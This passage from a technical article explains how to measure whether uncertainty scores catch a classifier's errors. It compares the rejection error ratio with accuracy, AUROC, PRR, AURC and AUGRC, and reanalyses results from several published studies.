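| Variance over 20 runs | 66.7% | 58.2% | 44.7% | 37.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 53.3% | 44.7% | 41.7% | 42.4% |

Top-class uncertainty seems to start low, but with 15 rejections that could easily be luck. The last two rows, variance and the Mahalanobis distance, switch order, and that comparison rests on more data. The ratio was 13 points higher for variance at a rejection rate of 5%, but about 5 points higher for the Mahalanobis distance at 15%. The formula for bands makes the contrast clearer. Among the sentences between 10% and 15% in each ranking, about 24% were wrong for variance and about 44% for the Mahalanobis distance.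 The change in macro-F1 also switched order. At 5% it was 2.3 points for variance and 1.5 for the Mahalanobis distance, and at 15% it was 3.8 and 4.6. The switch is still only suggestive, because the band contains about 65 sentences per score.

On Russian, by contrast, D for variance rose with the rejection rate, from 23.3% at a rate of 1% to 36.2% at 5%, 41.4% at 10% and 42.5% at 15%. The 1% figure comes from about a dozen sentences, but the 5% figure comes from about 50. D for the same score and type of model can therefore fall steeply in one language and rise in another, although larger samples are needed to confirm that the languages really differ.

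The local outlier factor was consistently weak. On Arabic, its D was 13.3% at a 1% rejection rate (2 errors in 15 rejections, both in the same fold) and 22.3% at a 15% rate, against a base error rate of about 17%. Across all five languages, its D at 15% was between 15% and 23%, or 1.2 to 1.5 times the base error rate. D was between 32% and 45% for top-class uncertainty, its averaged version and the Mahalanobis distance. Rejecting 10% of sentences by top-class uncertainty raised macro-F1 by about 3 points on average.

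The study's headline result at a rejection rate of 1% is an average D of 58.0% for the best methods. This is almost certainly too high, because it uses the best of the ten scores for each language, chosen separately on 10 to 20 rejected sentences. The study's baseline of 19.2% for random rejection is also too high, which makes the scores look worse than they were. The stated average accuracy of 81.8% would give a baseline of 18.2%, and the recall figures imply about 15%.

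Khallaf and Sharoff also looked at which errors the scores caught at a rejection rate of 10%. Many were long narrative sentences with several clauses, sentences dense with punctuation, or texts on topics such as health and technology that were missing from the training data. This suggests the scores respond to unusual text.

### The same scores on new kinds of text

The study then tested the classifier on text unlike its training data. One source was Vikidia, a children's encyclopedia, whose sentences were treated as simple, while those from the matching Wikipedia articles were treated as complex. The other was Simplext, which has 167 Spanish news sentences and 167 manually simplified ones. Catalan and Spanish were not among the five training languages. The model did much worse on all of these, with base error rates, estimated from its recall, of roughly 27% to 36%.

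The three figures in each cell below are D at rejection rates of 1%, 5% and 15%:

| Test set | Base error rate | Top-class uncertainty | Top-class uncertainty, averaged | Local outlier factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catalan encyclopedias | 36% | 40 / 32 / 44% | 65 / 52 / 54% | 45 / 38 / 38% |
| English encyclopedias | 27% | 35 / 36 / 44% | 62 / 54 / 53% | 48 / 36 / 28% |
| French encyclopedias | 34% | 42 / 41 / 46% | 49 / 51 / 49% | 56 / 45 / 39% |
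| Spanish news (Simplext) | 32% | 15 / 15 / 44% | 50 / 53 / 53% | 20 / 13 / 15% |

The curve for top-class uncertainty no longer falls on any of them. On Simplext, its D at a rejection rate of 5% was half the base error rate, so rejecting sentences at random would have caught more errors. The sentences between 5% and 15% in the ranking were wrong about 58% of the time, which brought D up to 44%. D may have been low at 5% because the model's least certain predictions were mostly "complex", and it was wrong on only about 21% of the sentences it called complex, compared with about 35% of those it called simple. The sample is small, though, since D at 5% is consistent with 13 errors in 85 rejections, 17 by each of the five trained models. If all five models judged the same 334 sentences, as these numbers suggest, the 85 rejections carry less information than 85 different sentences would.

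Averaging over 20 runs helped a lot here, although it had made no consistent difference on the original text. The averaged score's D stayed near 50% on all four test sets at rejection rates of 5% and 15%. With two categories, this means the rejected predictions were about as accurate as coin tosses. The rejection rate also hardly affected D. A high D can be misleading on such data. On English, the averaged score's D at a rate of 5% rose from 40.5% on the original text to 54.4% on the encyclopedias, but its lift fell from about 3.8 to about 2 because the model made many more errors.

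The ranking of the scores changes most clearly on the French encyclopedias. At a rate of 1%, the local outlier factor had the highest D of all ten scores, 56%, compared with 49% for averaged top-class uncertainty. At 15% it had the lowest, 39%, while averaged top-class uncertainty was still at 49%. The standard deviations between folds were only about 4 points at 1% and less than 2 at 15%. Of the sentences ranked between 5% and 15%, 36% were wrong, which is close to the base error rate, so the score was barely better than chance beyond the first few percent. On the Spanish encyclopedias, the local outlier factor was also the best score at 5%, with a D of 62.5%, but its D had dropped to 44.4% by 15%. Someone who tested these two languages only at one low rate would have chosen the local outlier factor, but would have ruled it out after testing only at 15%.

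Changes in macro-F1 mostly followed D. On the Catalan encyclopedias, however, top-class uncertainty had a D of 44% at a rejection rate of 15%, above the base error rate e of about 36%, yet macro-F1 fell by 0.1 points. Rejection always raises retained accuracy when D is above e, but it can still lower macro-F1 by removing many correct predictions from the category on which the model is already weaker. In Catalan, the model found only 49% of the complex sentences even before rejection.

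### A fixed rate or a fixed threshold

Khallaf and Sharoff rejected the same percentages of cases from every test set, which makes the comparison fair. But many deployed systems use a fixed uncertainty threshold to reject cases, so their rejection rate depends on the cases they receive.

The rejection rate can vary even when new cases come from the same source. Suppose a user wants to reject 5% of cases, so they set the threshold at the score of the 50th most uncertain case out of 1,000. Among 1,000 new cases from that source, usually about 30 to 70 will score above the threshold, because both samples vary by chance.

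Changes in the data can move the rejection rate much further. *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms* (2025) used thresholds on entropy to reject X-rays from several hospital collections. For an enlarged heart, this rejected 15.5% of cases in PadChest, 25.2% in NIH and 2.9% in MIMIC. For fluid in the lungs, the rate was 29.4% in NIH and 0.9% in MIMIC. Values of D measured at 29% and 1% rejection come from very different points on their curves, so the difference between them is little evidence of which score or model is better.

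A drifting rejection rate can change D even if the ranking stays the same. In the 1,000-case example, suppose a new scanner adds noise that raises every uncertainty score by the same amount without changing any prediction. A threshold that used to reject 50 cases might now reject 200. D would fall from 50% to 30%, and a user who watched only D might conclude that the score had stopped working. With the rejection rate fixed at 5%, D would stay at 50%.

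A fixed rejection rate does not adjust when the model really does get worse. If the model makes 200 errors in 1,000 cases instead of 100, a user who rejects 5% can still catch at most 50 of them. With a fixed threshold, the rejection rate can rise along with the errors if the score rises on the cases the model now gets wrong. A fixed rate also needs a group of cases to rank, so a system that handles cases one at a time has to estimate the cutoff from recent scores. However, a fixed rate keeps the reviewers' workload steady, unlike a fixed threshold.

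If the system will use a threshold, the evaluator should also test that threshold on new data and report the actual rejection rate alongside D.

### Which rates to report

It is best to plot the whole curve. Lambert and colleagues describe using the area under an accuracy-rejection curve as an overall score, but the plot is more useful because two curves that cross can have the same area and suit different users. The plot should include a line at e and an interval around D, so that readers can see how unreliable the jagged left-hand end is.

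A table of D at rejection rates of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%, plus the rate the system will use if that is different, covers most practical uses. Each row should give D, error capture, the number of rejected cases and the number of errors among them. It should also give the error rate among the newly rejected cases, which shows whether the extra rejections still caught errors. How many cases to reject depends on the effort of reviewing a case and the harm of missing an error.

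The lowest rejection rate reported should depend on the size of the test set. Telling a D of 20% from a baseline of 10% takes about 78 rejected cases, which means a rejection rate of at least 6% in the Arabic data, with its 1,299 sentences. A figure for 1% of such a small set is acceptable if it is given as counts, such as "5 errors in 15 rejections", so that readers can see how small the sample is. In a cross-validated study, the evaluator should add up the errors and rejections over the folds before dividing, since a mean and standard deviation of five percentages, each based on three sentences, hide how few cases there were.

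## Why can overall accuracy hide a useful score?

A model's overall accuracy depends only on its predictions, so it is the same whether the uncertainty score is excellent or useless. Accuracy after rejection depends on the score too, but if the user rejects 1% of cases, the other 99% are still in the average, so even a very good choice of rejections barely changes it.

### Three kinds of accuracy

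Once users can reject predictions, "accuracy" can mean the share of right predictions before any rejection, the share among the cases the user keeps, or the share of all cases that the user keeps and the model gets right. The last of these counts every rejection as a failure. It has no standard name, and "strict accuracy" will do. Here are all three for the 1,000-case example with 50 rejections:

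| | Formula | The example's score | Random rejection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall accuracy | 1 − e | 90% | 90% |
| Retained accuracy | 1 − (e − rD)/(1 − r) | 92.1% | 90% |
| Strict accuracy | 1 − e − r(1 − D) | 87.5% | 85.5% |

Overall accuracy doesn't depend on the uncertainty score, which is easy to forget because many new uncertainty methods also change the model. Mahin and Li (2026), in *Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions*, trained a model to decide from an image and a few patient details whether a lesion needs a biopsy. Its "evidential" output layer produces an uncertainty score along with each prediction. When they replaced that layer with an ordinary softmax, overall accuracy fell from 92.4% to 88.7%. This drop is evidence that the evidential layer improves the predictions, but it doesn't show whether the uncertainty score finds the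 wrong ones.

In the example, strict accuracy is two points higher when predictions are rejected by score than when they are rejected at random. But it can never exceed overall accuracy, because rejecting a wrong prediction leaves it unchanged and rejecting a right one lowers it. Anyone who judged a system by strict accuracy would therefore have no reason to reject anything.

### How much rejection raises accuracy

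Subtracting overall accuracy from retained accuracy gives the gain from rejection:

gain = e − (e − rD)/(1 − r) = r(D − e)/(1 − r)

Rejecting the flagged cases raises accuracy on the kept cases by (D − e) × r/(1 − r), where r is the fraction of cases rejected, D is the error rate among them, and e is the error rate over all cases. The factor r/(1 − r), the number of rejected cases per kept case, is small at low rejection rates. With r = 1%, D = 60% and e = 10%, the gain is 0.01 × 0.50/0.99, or about half a percentage point, even though the flagged cases are wrong six times as often as cases picked at random.

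| Cases rejected | D | Excess | r/(1 − r) | Gain in retained accuracy | Gain from a perfect score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 60% | 50 points | 0.010 | 0.5 points | 0.9 points |
| 50 | 50% | 40 points | 0.053 | 2.1 points | 4.7 points |
| 200 | 30% | 20 points | 0.25 | 5.0 points | 10.0 points |
| 500 | 17% | 7 points | 1 | 7.0 points | 10.0 points |

The gain is smallest in the row where the flagged cases are most often wrong. Even a perfect uncertainty score would add only 0.9 points there.

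A half-point gain can also be mistaken for noise because it is smaller than the standard error of accuracy, which is about 0.95 points for an accuracy of 90% measured on 1,000 cases. That standard error describes how accuracy would vary between different test sets, but here the 90.0% and 90.5% come from the same cases. Rejecting ten cases at random would typically move retained accuracy by about 0.1 points, so half a point is about five times the usual movement. At a fixed rejection rate on fixed predictions, retained accuracy is D on a different scale, so a test against random rejection gives the same p-value for both.

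Because D lies between 0 and 100%, under the same scaling two scores that rank the same predictions can differ in retained accuracy by at most r/(1 − r). This limit is about 1 percentage point at a rejection rate of 1% and 5.3 points at 5%.

*GCUL* (Fan, Zhang and Chen, 2026), a study of classifying emotion in short texts, uses the same relation in other symbols. It defines a "selectivity score" in terms of the error capture rate and the share of correct predictions rejected. The score simplifies to (D − e)/(1 − r), the gain in retained accuracy divided by the rejection rate r. In the example, retained accuracy rises by 0.51 points per percent of cases rejected when the rejection rate is 1%, and by 0.14 points per percent when it is 50%.

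### Recovering D from published accuracies

Many studies report accuracy before and after rejection but not D. Rearranging the formula recovers it:

D = e + gain × (1 − r)/r

This works only if both accuracies refer to the same predictions. It also magnifies rounding error. If both accuracies are rounded to one decimal place, D could be off by about 1 point at a rejection rate of 10% and by about 10 points at 1%.

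*Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (Leibig, Allken and colleagues, 2017) reports an early large test. A network looked for signs of diabetic eye disease in 53,576 photographs of retinas, and its uncertainty score was the standard deviation of its output over repeated runs with dropout. When the most uncertain 20% of images were referred to a doctor, accuracy on the rest was at least 90%, compared with about 87% after random referral. With an overall error rate e of about 13%, the error rate D among the referred images is at least 25%. Rounding in the 87% figure could put that minimum anywhere from 22.5% to 27.5%. The 3-point gain in accuracy therefore came from referring images that the network got wrong about twice as often as average.

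Leibig and colleagues also found that the 95% confidence intervals for uncertainty-based and random referral stopped overlapping before 2% of images had been referred. With 2% referred, even a perfect score could raise accuracy by only 1.8 points. They could detect such a small difference because 2% of their test set is more than 1,000 images.

Mahin and Li report an accuracy of 92.4% on all lesions, 95.1% after referring the most uncertain 10%, and 98.2% after referring 20%. They count 761 errors in 10,010 lesions, a base error rate of 7.6%, consistent with the reported accuracy. D, the error rate among referred lesions, is then about 32% when 10% are referred (31.5% to 32.4% with rounding) and about 31% when 20% are referred.

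Here accuracy gives a misleading picture of the ranking. The model was wrong on 32% of the first tenth of lesions referred and about 30% of the next tenth, yet accuracy on the remaining lesions rose by 2.7 points after the first referral and 3.1 points after the second. The second gain was larger because the model was wrong on only 4.9% of the lesions left after the first referral, so the error rate in the next tenth was further above the pool's average.

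*Epistemic Uncertainty-Aware Defect Detection for Quality Control in Medical Device Manufacturing* (Butt, Romanelli and de Guzman, 2026) describes a network with an extra output for abstaining. On simulated data about soldering defects, accuracy rose from 95.10% to 98.17% with just under 10% of cases rejected. The base error rate was 4.9%, so D, the error rate among rejected cases, is about 33% if 10% were rejected and about 36% if 9% were. Rounding the accuracies to two decimal places hardly affects D. A bigger problem is that the paper appears to compare an ordinary network with another trained to abstain, and their predictions may differ. If the abstaining network's error rate without rejection were 5.9% instead of 4.9%, D would be about 43% with 10% of cases rejected.

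Butt and colleagues also tested a harder version of the simulation and real reports of faulty medical devices from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This table puts all the results together, taking the rejection rate in their three tests to be 10%:

| Study | r | Accuracy before and after | e | D | Lift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leibig and colleagues | 20% | 87% → at least 90% | 13% | at least about 25% | at least about 1.9 |
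| Mahin and Li | 10% | 92.4% → 95.1% | 7.6% | 32% | 4.2 |
| Mahin and Li | 20% | 92.4% → 98.2% | 7.6% | 31% | 4.1 |
| Butt and colleagues, simulated | 10% | 95.10% → 98.17% | 4.9% | 33% | 6.6 |
| Butt and colleagues, simulated, harder | 10% | 87.59% → 89.94% | 12.4% | 34% | 2.7 |
| Butt and colleagues, FDA reports | 10% | 94.68% → 97.23% | 5.3% | 28% | 5.3 |

In both simulations, about a third of the rejected predictions were wrong. But the relative reduction in error, which Butt and colleagues emphasise, was 63% on the easier simulation and 19% on the harder one. This reduction equals (lift − 1) × r/(1 − r), where r is the fraction of predictions rejected and lift is the error rate among rejected predictions divided by the base error rate. It therefore depends heavily on the base error rate, and the model made two and a half times as many errors on the harder data.

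### The ALARM study

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *ALARM* that accuracy understates how useful an uncertainty score is. Their system looks for unusual events in home-security videos, such as an unsupervised child outdoors. Five language models that can also process images each describe a video, judge whether it is normal, and then reconsider that judgement using a list of rules. The final prediction is a majority vote. The uncertainty score is a weighted sum of how much the descriptions differ, how much the reasoning differs, and how likely the models are to change their judgement when they reconsider.

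With 5% of videos rejected, accuracy on the remaining videos was 84.34% using this score and 81.62% using random dropping. Zhang and colleagues say that concluding from this 2.72-point gap that the score adds little would be a "tempting misimpression". They instead plot D, "the ratio of detected misclassification in the rejected cases". At low rejection rates, most of the rejected videos were misclassified. D fell gradually as the rejection rate rose but stayed above the flat line for random dropping.

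They also tested four existing uncertainty scores. LAC and APS come from research on prediction sets, in which a model gives several possible answers instead of one. ICL-EU and ICL-AU measure how predictions depend on the examples in the prompt and on the model's settings. The values of D below follow from the accuracies, assuming that all the scores ranked the same majority-vote predictions:

| Score | Retained accuracy at r = 5% | Gain over random dropping | D |
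| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALARM | 84.34% | 2.72 points | 70% |
| LAC | 83.53% | 1.91 points | 55% |
| ICL-EU | 83.45% | 1.83 points | 53% |
| ICL-AU | 81.78% | 0.16 points | 21% |
| APS | 81.61% | −0.01 points | 18% |
| Random dropping | 81.62% | – | 18% |

A D of 70% is much more impressive than a gain of 2.72 points, but it rests on very few videos. Zhang and colleagues put a fifth of their 1,203 videos in the test set, and 5% of those is about 12. If 8 of the 12 were misclassified, the 95% Wilson interval for D would be 39% to 86%. Random dropping would find that many errors only about once in 5,000 draws, so the score almost certainly beats chance. The evidence that it beats LAC is weak, since a gap of 15 points is about two videos. (The accuracies may be averages over several test sets, in which case the estimates are steadier than this.)

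At rejection rates of 5% and 10%, the combined score and its three components had very similar retained accuracies. Zhang and colleagues explain that too few videos had been rejected to separate the scores. The multiplier also compresses the differences, so a 10-point difference in D changes retained accuracy by only 0.5 points at a 5% rate and 1.1 points at a 10% rate. Plotting D instead would enlarge the differences and the noise by the same factor. Only about 12 or 24 videos are rejected at these rates, so a 10-point difference in D amounts to one or two videos.

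Accuracy on the retained videos was highest at a rejection rate of 25%. This accuracy stops rising when the next videos to be rejected are wrong no more often than the ones that would remain, so the plateau suggests that the score carried little information beyond the most uncertain quarter of videos. Zhang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the removal of correctly classified videos, but rejection removes some of those at every rate.

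The choice of baseline matters too. Zhang and colleagues also report that rejecting a small fraction of videos improved accuracy by 7.75 points over an earlier system. But dropping videos at random beat that system by 5.03 points, and random dropping doesn't raise accuracy on average. Those 5.03 points must have come from better predictions, which leaves 2.72 points for the uncertainty score.

The accuracies reported for the second test in *ALARM*, on photographs of wounds, aren't comparable. At a rejection rate of 5%, retained accuracy was 91.72% for the ALARM score, 88.53% for random dropping and 84.40% for APS. These figures would give the ALARM score a D of 72% against a baseline of 11%. But ALARM and APS differ by 7.3 points, and two scores that rank the same predictions can't differ by more than 5.3 points at this rate. The rows must involve different predictions, test images or rejection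 rates, so the 72% is unreliable. Also, 5% of the test set was only about four photographs. The plot of D is better evidence because it is based on a direct count of errors, and it also shows that most of the photographs rejected at low rates were misclassified.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Strict accuracy is the usual way to rank language models, because most benchmarks give no credit for an unanswered question. Ravikumar (*The Missing "I Don't Know"*, 2026) points out that a blind guess on MMLU, a widely used test with four options per question, earns 0.25 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. A guess earns less on tests where the model must write its own answer, such as GSM8K's maths problems, but it still can't score lower than abstaining.

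Suppose a model knows the answers to 80 of 100 four-option questions and can only guess at the other 20. If it answers everything, it gets about 85 right. If an uncertainty score ranks the 20 guesses as most uncertain and the user rejects them, D, the share of rejected predictions that are wrong, is about 75%, five times the base error rate of 15%. Retained accuracy is 100%. But strict accuracy, which counts rejections as wrong, is only 80%, so a leaderboard that uses it would rank the system with rejection below the same model without it. In general, rejecting a fraction r of predictions lowers strict accuracy by r(1 − D), which is zero only if every rejected prediction is wrong.

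In 2026, Kalai and colleagues wrote about why language models produce confident falsehoods. According to Ravikumar, they call for changing how the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards are scored and for checking how models behave under several explicit confidence targets. Ravikumar proposes reporting right, wrong and abstained answers separately.

A penalty for wrong answers can make abstaining score higher than guessing. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses a rule that gives one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining, and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is a stated confidence threshold. With t = 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, so the model in the example scores 85 − 15 = 70 if it answers everything and 80 if it abstains instead of guessing. Under this rule, rejecting a group of predictions raises the total whenever D for that group is above 1 − t.

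Such a penalty can greatly change results. Ravikumar describes an index by Jackson and colleagues (2025) that deducts a fixed one point for each wrong answer. Only 3 of 36 models scored above zero on it, and the other 33 would have done at least as well by never answering.

This problem is worse for AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) cites a finding by Kapoor and colleagues that graders of web agents give the same score, zero, to an agent that abstains and one that leaks a user's credit card details.

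Accuracy-only scoring rewards guessing as a matter of simple arithmetic, but the evidence that this reward makes language models guess is much weaker. Ravikumar cites a study by Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) in which training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, but that average covers only two pairs of models.

### When retained accuracy is the better measure

Despite these problems, retained accuracy is the standard way to judge a classifier that can abstain. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) plots retained accuracy against coverage, the fraction of cases kept, to evaluate such classifiers. This makes sense because people who rely on the predictions see only the ones that were kept, whereas D describes the rejected ones.

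Suppose a system makes a million predictions, of which 10% are wrong, and the user rejects 1,000 of them. Even if all 1,000 are wrong, accuracy rises only from 90% to 90.09%. For someone who cares about the quality of the output, the D of 100% is misleading, because the small accuracy gain correctly reflects how little the output improved.

Users often choose a target accuracy first, then set the rejection rate to meet it. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) sets a target such as 95% for the kept predictions, both overall and within each class, and looks for methods that meet the target while keeping as many cases as possible. In the 1,000-case example, reaching 95% takes 200 rejections, and D has fallen to 30% by then. A perfect score would need only 53 rejections, and random rejection would not be expected to reach the target. A user with this target should choose the score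 that reaches it with the fewest rejections, even if another score has a higher D at a rejection rate of 1%.

At high rejection rates, D can also make a successful system look wasteful. On the FDA reports, Butt and colleagues achieved nearly perfect accuracy by rejecting about 30% of cases. Because the base error rate was only 5.3%, D could not have been higher than about 18%, and the model would have classified at least four out of five rejected reports correctly. That is a poor result if reviewing a report is expensive, but a good one if the only requirement is that the remaining classifications are right.

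## When do other measures of uncertainty disagree with the ratio?

Most papers on uncertainty scores report measures other than D, and some of these can rank two scores in the opposite order. If the scores are compared on the same predictions at a fixed rejection rate, no sensible measure calculated from the four-cell table can do this, because r and e fix the totals and leave only one count free. Measures that average over all rejection rates can reverse the order if the two curves of D cross. Calibration measures depend on a score's values as well as its ranking, so they can reverse the order even if the curves never cross.

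### Measures at a single rejection rate

Condessa and colleagues proposed three measures for classifiers that can reject. In the notation of the four-cell table (p wrong and q right predictions rejected, s wrong and t right ones kept), they are:

- nonrejected accuracy: t/(s + t), which is retained accuracy under another name
- classification quality: (p + t)/n, the share of cases for which rejecting or keeping was the right decision
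- rejection quality: (p/q) ÷ [(p + s)/(q + t)], the number of wrong predictions per right one among the rejected cases, divided by the same number for all cases

Classification quality equals 1 − e + r(2D − 1), so rejection raises it only if D, the share of rejected predictions that are errors, is above 50%. In the 1,000-case example, it is 90% with no rejection, 90.2% after 10 rejections, 90% after 50 and 82% after 200. The last 150 rejections lower it because they catch 35 errors but remove 115 right predictions, and the measure counts a needless rejection as heavily as a silent failure. Quality peaks where the error rate among the next predictions to be rejected falls to one half. Condessa and colleagues regard this peak as an advantage over accuracy-rejection curves, which don't single out any rejection rate. But the rejection rate at the peak is best only for a user who considers both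 mistakes equally bad.

Rejection quality is lift calculated with odds instead of proportions:

rejection quality = [D/(1 − D)] ÷ [e/(1 − e)]

Rearranging the counts gives [p/(p + s)] ÷ [q/(q + t)], the share of errors rejected divided by the share of correct predictions rejected. Statisticians call this the positive likelihood ratio, and Nicholls proposed it for drug screening. In the example with 50 rejections, it is 9, while lift is 5.

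Condessa and colleagues illustrate their measures with a classifier that rejects 20% of cases. Its retained accuracy is 62.5%, classification quality is 65% and rejection quality is 3.67. Out of every 100 predictions, it must therefore reject 15 wrong and 5 right ones and keep 30 wrong and 50 right ones. This makes D 15/20, or 75%, and e 45/100, or 45%. Lift is only 1.67, out of a possible 2.22.

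The gap between lift and rejection quality can be much wider. The documentation for reject has an example with 2,000 synthetic cases, in which the model was wrong on 973 of the 1,000 cases the program rejected and 124 of the 1,000 it kept. The error rate is 97.3% among rejected cases (D) and 54.9% overall (e), so lift is 1.77, but rejection quality is 29.7.

Lift and rejection quality diverge because rejection quality equals lift × (1 − e)/(1 − D). Lift can't exceed 1/e, which is 1.82 here, and the score's lift is already close to that. Rejection quality has no maximum, because 1 − D shrinks towards zero as D approaches 100%. If the score had rejected 13 more errors and 13 fewer correct predictions, lift would have risen only to 1.80, but rejection quality would have almost doubled, to 58. Rejection quality is infinite if a score rejects only errors, even if it rejects just one and misses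 the other 1,096. When D and e are both small, the two measures are nearly equal. With a D of 1% and an e of 0.1%, lift is 10 and rejection quality is 10.1.

A synthetic test by Condessa and colleagues shows how rejection quality can distinguish two uncertainty scores. Points come from four overlapping round clusters, one per class, centred at the corners of a square, and the classifier assigns each point to the nearest centre. The first score is top-class uncertainty, and the second is highest when the two largest probabilities are close together. The classifier is wrong 75% of the time at the middle of the square, where all four classes are equally likely, and about 58% of the time on average along the borders between neighbouring classes. Top-class uncertainty ranks the middle as most uncertain, but the second score ranks the middle and the borders equally, because the two largest probabilities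 are equal in both places. At very low rejection rates, D is therefore about 75% for the first score and 58% for the second. With a base error rate of 29%, these give lifts of 2.6 and 2.0 and rejection qualities of 7.3 and 3.3, while retained accuracy would barely differ.

All these measures still agree about which score is better at any one rejection rate. Condessa and colleagues also identify two situations in which one score is clearly better although the rejection rates differ. A score is better if it rejects fewer cases and leaves the same number of silent failures, or if it rejects more cases and keeps the same number of right predictions, since all the extra rejections are then errors. The better score has the higher D in both situations. Any other comparison between different rates depends on the costs of errors and rejections. For such comparisons, they define a "relative optimality".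 When a user moves to a higher rate with the same score, it equals 2q − 1, where q is the error rate among the newly rejected cases.

### Measures that average over all rejection rates

If one score has a higher D than another at every rejection rate below 100%, every ranking measure below puts it first. If the curves cross, the result depends on how much weight the measure gives to each part of the ranking.

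The most familiar of these measures is failure AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct prediction. The formula in *PropUQ-MAS* (2026) counts a tie as half. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Here the curve plots the share of errors rejected against the share of correct predictions rejected. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) includes a proof that the area under this curve equals the probability defined above. Random scores get 0.5 and perfect scores get 1.

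Failure AUROC, or F, also determines the area under the error capture curve, which plots rD/e against r. Choose one error at random, and choose one case at random from the whole test set. The height of the curve at r is the share of errors in the top r of the ranking, so the average height is the probability that the chosen error ranks above the chosen case. That case is a correct prediction with probability 1 − e, and the error then ranks higher with probability F. Otherwise the case is itself an error, and the probability is one half. So:

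area under the error capture curve = (1 − e)F + e/2

If the errors in the 1,000-case example lie evenly within each band, F is about 0.78 and the area is about 0.75.

Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, describe a measure called the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). It uses the curve of errors that remain, e − rD, when a person corrects every rejected prediction. Random rejection gives a straight line from e to zero, and oracle rejection reaches zero at r = e. PRR is the area between the random line and the score's curve, divided by the area between the random line and the oracle's curve. For right-or-wrong errors it can be worked out from the formula above:

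- The area between the random line and the score's curve is e × [(1 − e)F + e/2 − 1/2] = e(1 − e)(F − 1/2).
- For the oracle F is 1, so the area is e(1 − e)/2.
- Dividing the first by the second gives PRR = 2F − 1.

A paper that reports both this PRR and failure AUROC is therefore reporting the same result twice. In the 1,000-case example, PRR is about 0.56.

The formula doesn't apply to errors that vary by degree. Malinin and Gales mainly used PRR with such errors, measuring the quality of each translated or transcribed sentence. Their best uncertainty score had a PRR of 65.9% on clean recordings of people reading books aloud, but 45.8% on English-to-German translation. They attribute the gap partly to the quality measure for translations, which compares words with a reference and so can penalise a good translation that uses different words. *MADE* also uses a graded measure, the overlap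 between the predicted and correct sets of labels, so its PRR isn't 2F − 1 either.

Other researchers use the name PRR for a different calculation. In the LM-Polygraph software package for evaluating uncertainty in language models, *Source code for lm_polygraph.ue_metrics.pred_rej_area* averages the mean quality of the retained answers over the rejection rates. *PropUQ-MAS* and *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) also start from the accuracy of the retained answers, then rescale the area so that random rejection gets 0 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Because only the retained answers are scored, random rejection gives a flat line instead of a falling one, as *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) points out. In the 1,000-case example, scoring only the retained answers gives 0.61 instead of 0.56.

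The retained version also needs some arbitrary choices. At a rejection rate of 100% there are no answers left to average, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) gives this empty set a quality of 1. LM-Polygraph can stop at a lower rejection rate, such as 50%. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) cites a report that going beyond 50% distorts the results. Published PRRs are comparable only if they use the same formula and range of rejection rates.

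The closest relative of D among these measures is the area under the precision-recall curve, with errors as the class to detect. *STEP* (2026) calls it AUPR-E, to distinguish it from the version that treats correct predictions as the class to detect. Precision here is D, so the area is the average value of D at the positions of the errors. A theorem in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) shows how it differs from failure AUROC. If f is the share of right predictions ranked above an error, and r is the share of all cases ranked above it, then:

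- failure AUROC = 1 − average of f
- AUPR-E = 1 − (1 − e) × average of f/r

Dividing by r gives more weight to ranking mistakes near the top. Placing a correct prediction above an error lowers AUPR-E ten times as much when the error is at the 5% position as when it is at the 50% position. It lowers failure AUROC by the same amount in both cases.

AUPR-E depends on the base error rate e, as D does. Malinin and Gales used it to test how well uncertainty scores find wrongly transcribed words and word fragments. The best uncertainty score had an AUPR-E of 36.3% on clean recordings, where 3.8% of these units were wrong, and 74.6% on recordings of meetings, where 41.2% were wrong. The AUPR-E for meetings is about twice as high, but it is less than twice the base error rate, while the one for clean recordings is more than nine times the base error rate. Joining the points of the curve with straight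 lines can also overestimate the area. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* notes that a constant score then gets (1 + e)/2 instead of e, which is 55% when the base error rate is 10%.

### AURC and AUGRC

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, describe the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) as the most common whole-curve measure for classifiers that can reject. Risk is the error rate among the kept cases, and coverage is the share of cases kept. They propose replacing it with the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), which uses silent failures as a share of all cases:

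- AURC = ∫₀¹ (e − rD)/(1 − r) dr
- AUGRC = ∫₀¹ (e − rD) dr = (1 − F)e(1 − e) + e²/2

Lower is better for both AURC and AUGRC. AUGRC is the area under the rejection curve that Malinin and Gales use for PRR, so for fixed predictions it always ranks uncertainty scores in the same order as failure AUROC. AURC can rank them differently because it divides by the share of cases kept, which weights the model's most confident errors heavily. Among 1,000 cases, an error on the most confident prediction adds about 11 times as much to AURC as an error in the middle of the ranking, but only twice as much to AUGRC.

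Traub and colleagues set out five requirements for a whole-curve measure:

1. It should depend on both the classifier's accuracy and the score's ranking of errors.
2. Improving either one without changing the other should improve the measure.
3. The part that describes the ranking should have a simple interpretation, as AUROC does.
4. It should work with any kind of uncertainty score.
5. It should work with other definitions of error, such as the quality of a tumour outline.

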